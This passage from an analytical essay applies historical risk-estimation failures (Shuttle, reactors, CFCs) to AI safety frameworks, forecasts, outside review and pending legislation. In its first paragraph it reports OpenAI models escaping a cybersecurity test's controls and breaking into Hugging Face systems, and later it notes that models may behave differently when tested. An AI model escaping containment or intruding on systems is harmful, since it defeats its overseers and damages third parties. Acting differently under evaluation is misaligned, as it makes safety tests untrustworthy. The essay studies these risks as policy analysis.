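**Calculated probabilities deserve suspicion when they lack failure data.** NASA managers' estimate of the Shuttle's risk was far too low, as were later estimates of the risk of large radioactive releases from reactors. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, greatly overestimating the failure rate of embedded chips. Similar suspicion should therefore apply to calculations that an AI-assisted attack would almost certainly fail and to calculations that it would probably succeed. For AI, the nearest thing to failure data is a record of broken safeguards, banned accounts and accidents. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls around a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic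 governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Such incidents are better evidence about containment than a diagram of how it should work.

**Developers should allow for dangers they have not listed.** Atmospheric models left out the reactions that caused the ozone hole, the Reactor Safety Study overlooked deaths from evacuation, and the Office of Technology Assessment did not expect a poorer country to develop uranium enrichment. Google bases its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so there is no threshold for an unforeseen path. A partial remedy is to add general triggers for a new assessment, such as a large jump in overall ability or a serious incident, that apply even if no listed threshold is near. These triggers should not by themselves stop a release, because almost anything could be an unlisted danger.

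Safeguards take time to build, so developers should prepare them before the date a capability is expected. AI reached the forecast levels in virology and competition mathematics years early, though other technologies, such as driverless taxis and molecular machines, were late. OpenAI had to pause some work on its Astra model because the company's security was not ready for it. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones to provide a margin. Anthropic once required a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, then dropped the figure because it could not predict abilities that precisely. A margin based on time, such as having safeguards ready two years before the median forecast, would be easier to apply.

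Forecasts of AI capabilities should be specific enough to score. Many of the Office of Technology Assessment's warnings were too vague for that, and threshold terms such as "significantly help" and "severe scale" are no clearer. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave "significant help" towards new biological weapons if the phrase was read literally, and it revised that threshold in May. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, would be a good place for forecasts with a probability and a deadline. For example, a report could give a 10% chance that, by the end of 2027, a quarter of novices with AI will complete the core tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial.

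**AI companies should decide in advance when to lift a safeguard.** The 1976 guidelines on gene splicing, unlike the pause before them, had no planned end and outlasted much of the evidence for them. AI companies have relaxed some of their thresholds. In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model would no longer need ASL-3 safeguards for reaching its original threshold for copying itself and surviving on its own. Reaching that threshold would instead lead to more tests. The decision may have been right, but without a condition set beforehand, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is responding to evidence or to commercial pressure. A company could promise, for example, to relax its biology filters if two large independent trials ruled out an increase of 50% or more in novices' success.

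### Costs, differences and conflicts of interest

Triggering safeguards early burdens useful work. Filters can block legitimate biologists, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a substantial cost for a company that spends billions on computing, and a reason to introduce safeguards in stages, starting with cheap ones such as logging. It does not justify waiting for proof in every case.

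False alarms could also make later warnings less credible, as critics say happened after GPT-2. The experiments on weather warnings suggest that stating a probability reduces this loss of credibility. "We cannot rule it out" is honest but uninformative, because it could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Companies that use the phrase should also state roughly how likely they think the hazard is.

A deeper objection is that AI is unlike reactors or CFCs. A model might behave differently when it is being tested, which a reactor doesn't do, so the historical rate of missed alarms may understate the rate for AI. Some mistakes with AI are also easier to correct, because companies can update a filter within days, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades. Releasing a model's weights is an exception, since nobody can recall every copy. These differences make it unwise to apply past error rates to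 AI. The case for the five changes is stronger because it rests mainly on how people estimate and organise, and AI companies, like the organisations in the earlier cases, have to rely on incomplete calculations and on managers with an interest in the answer.

The most serious problem is that the people judging the risk have an interest in the answer. The Shuttle's managers were far more optimistic than its engineers, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept an unwelcome study secret. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one.

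AI companies now face some outside scrutiny. Anthropic's policy requires an independent review when a risk report covers models past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewer must have no financial stake in the company. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four organisations places inside the company to assess its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessors can expose a bad judgement, but the company still makes the decision.

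### Proposals for legal and shared limits

A company that acts alone can fall behind less careful rivals, so several proposals in late 2026 would bind all developers. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

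This kind of general measure does not depend on a list of dangers, but it reveals little about any particular one. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it also misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Anthropic's own policy contains a more limited form of coordination. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match their precautions and to delay its models until it does.

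Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. The wait would give testers time to catch up, but it is far too short for another eight-week laboratory trial with novices and a full analysis. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit established companies.

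Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would address self-assessment most directly, by placing government evaluators inside companies and allowing limits on how fast abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas OpenAI took less than four weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra had a critical ability.
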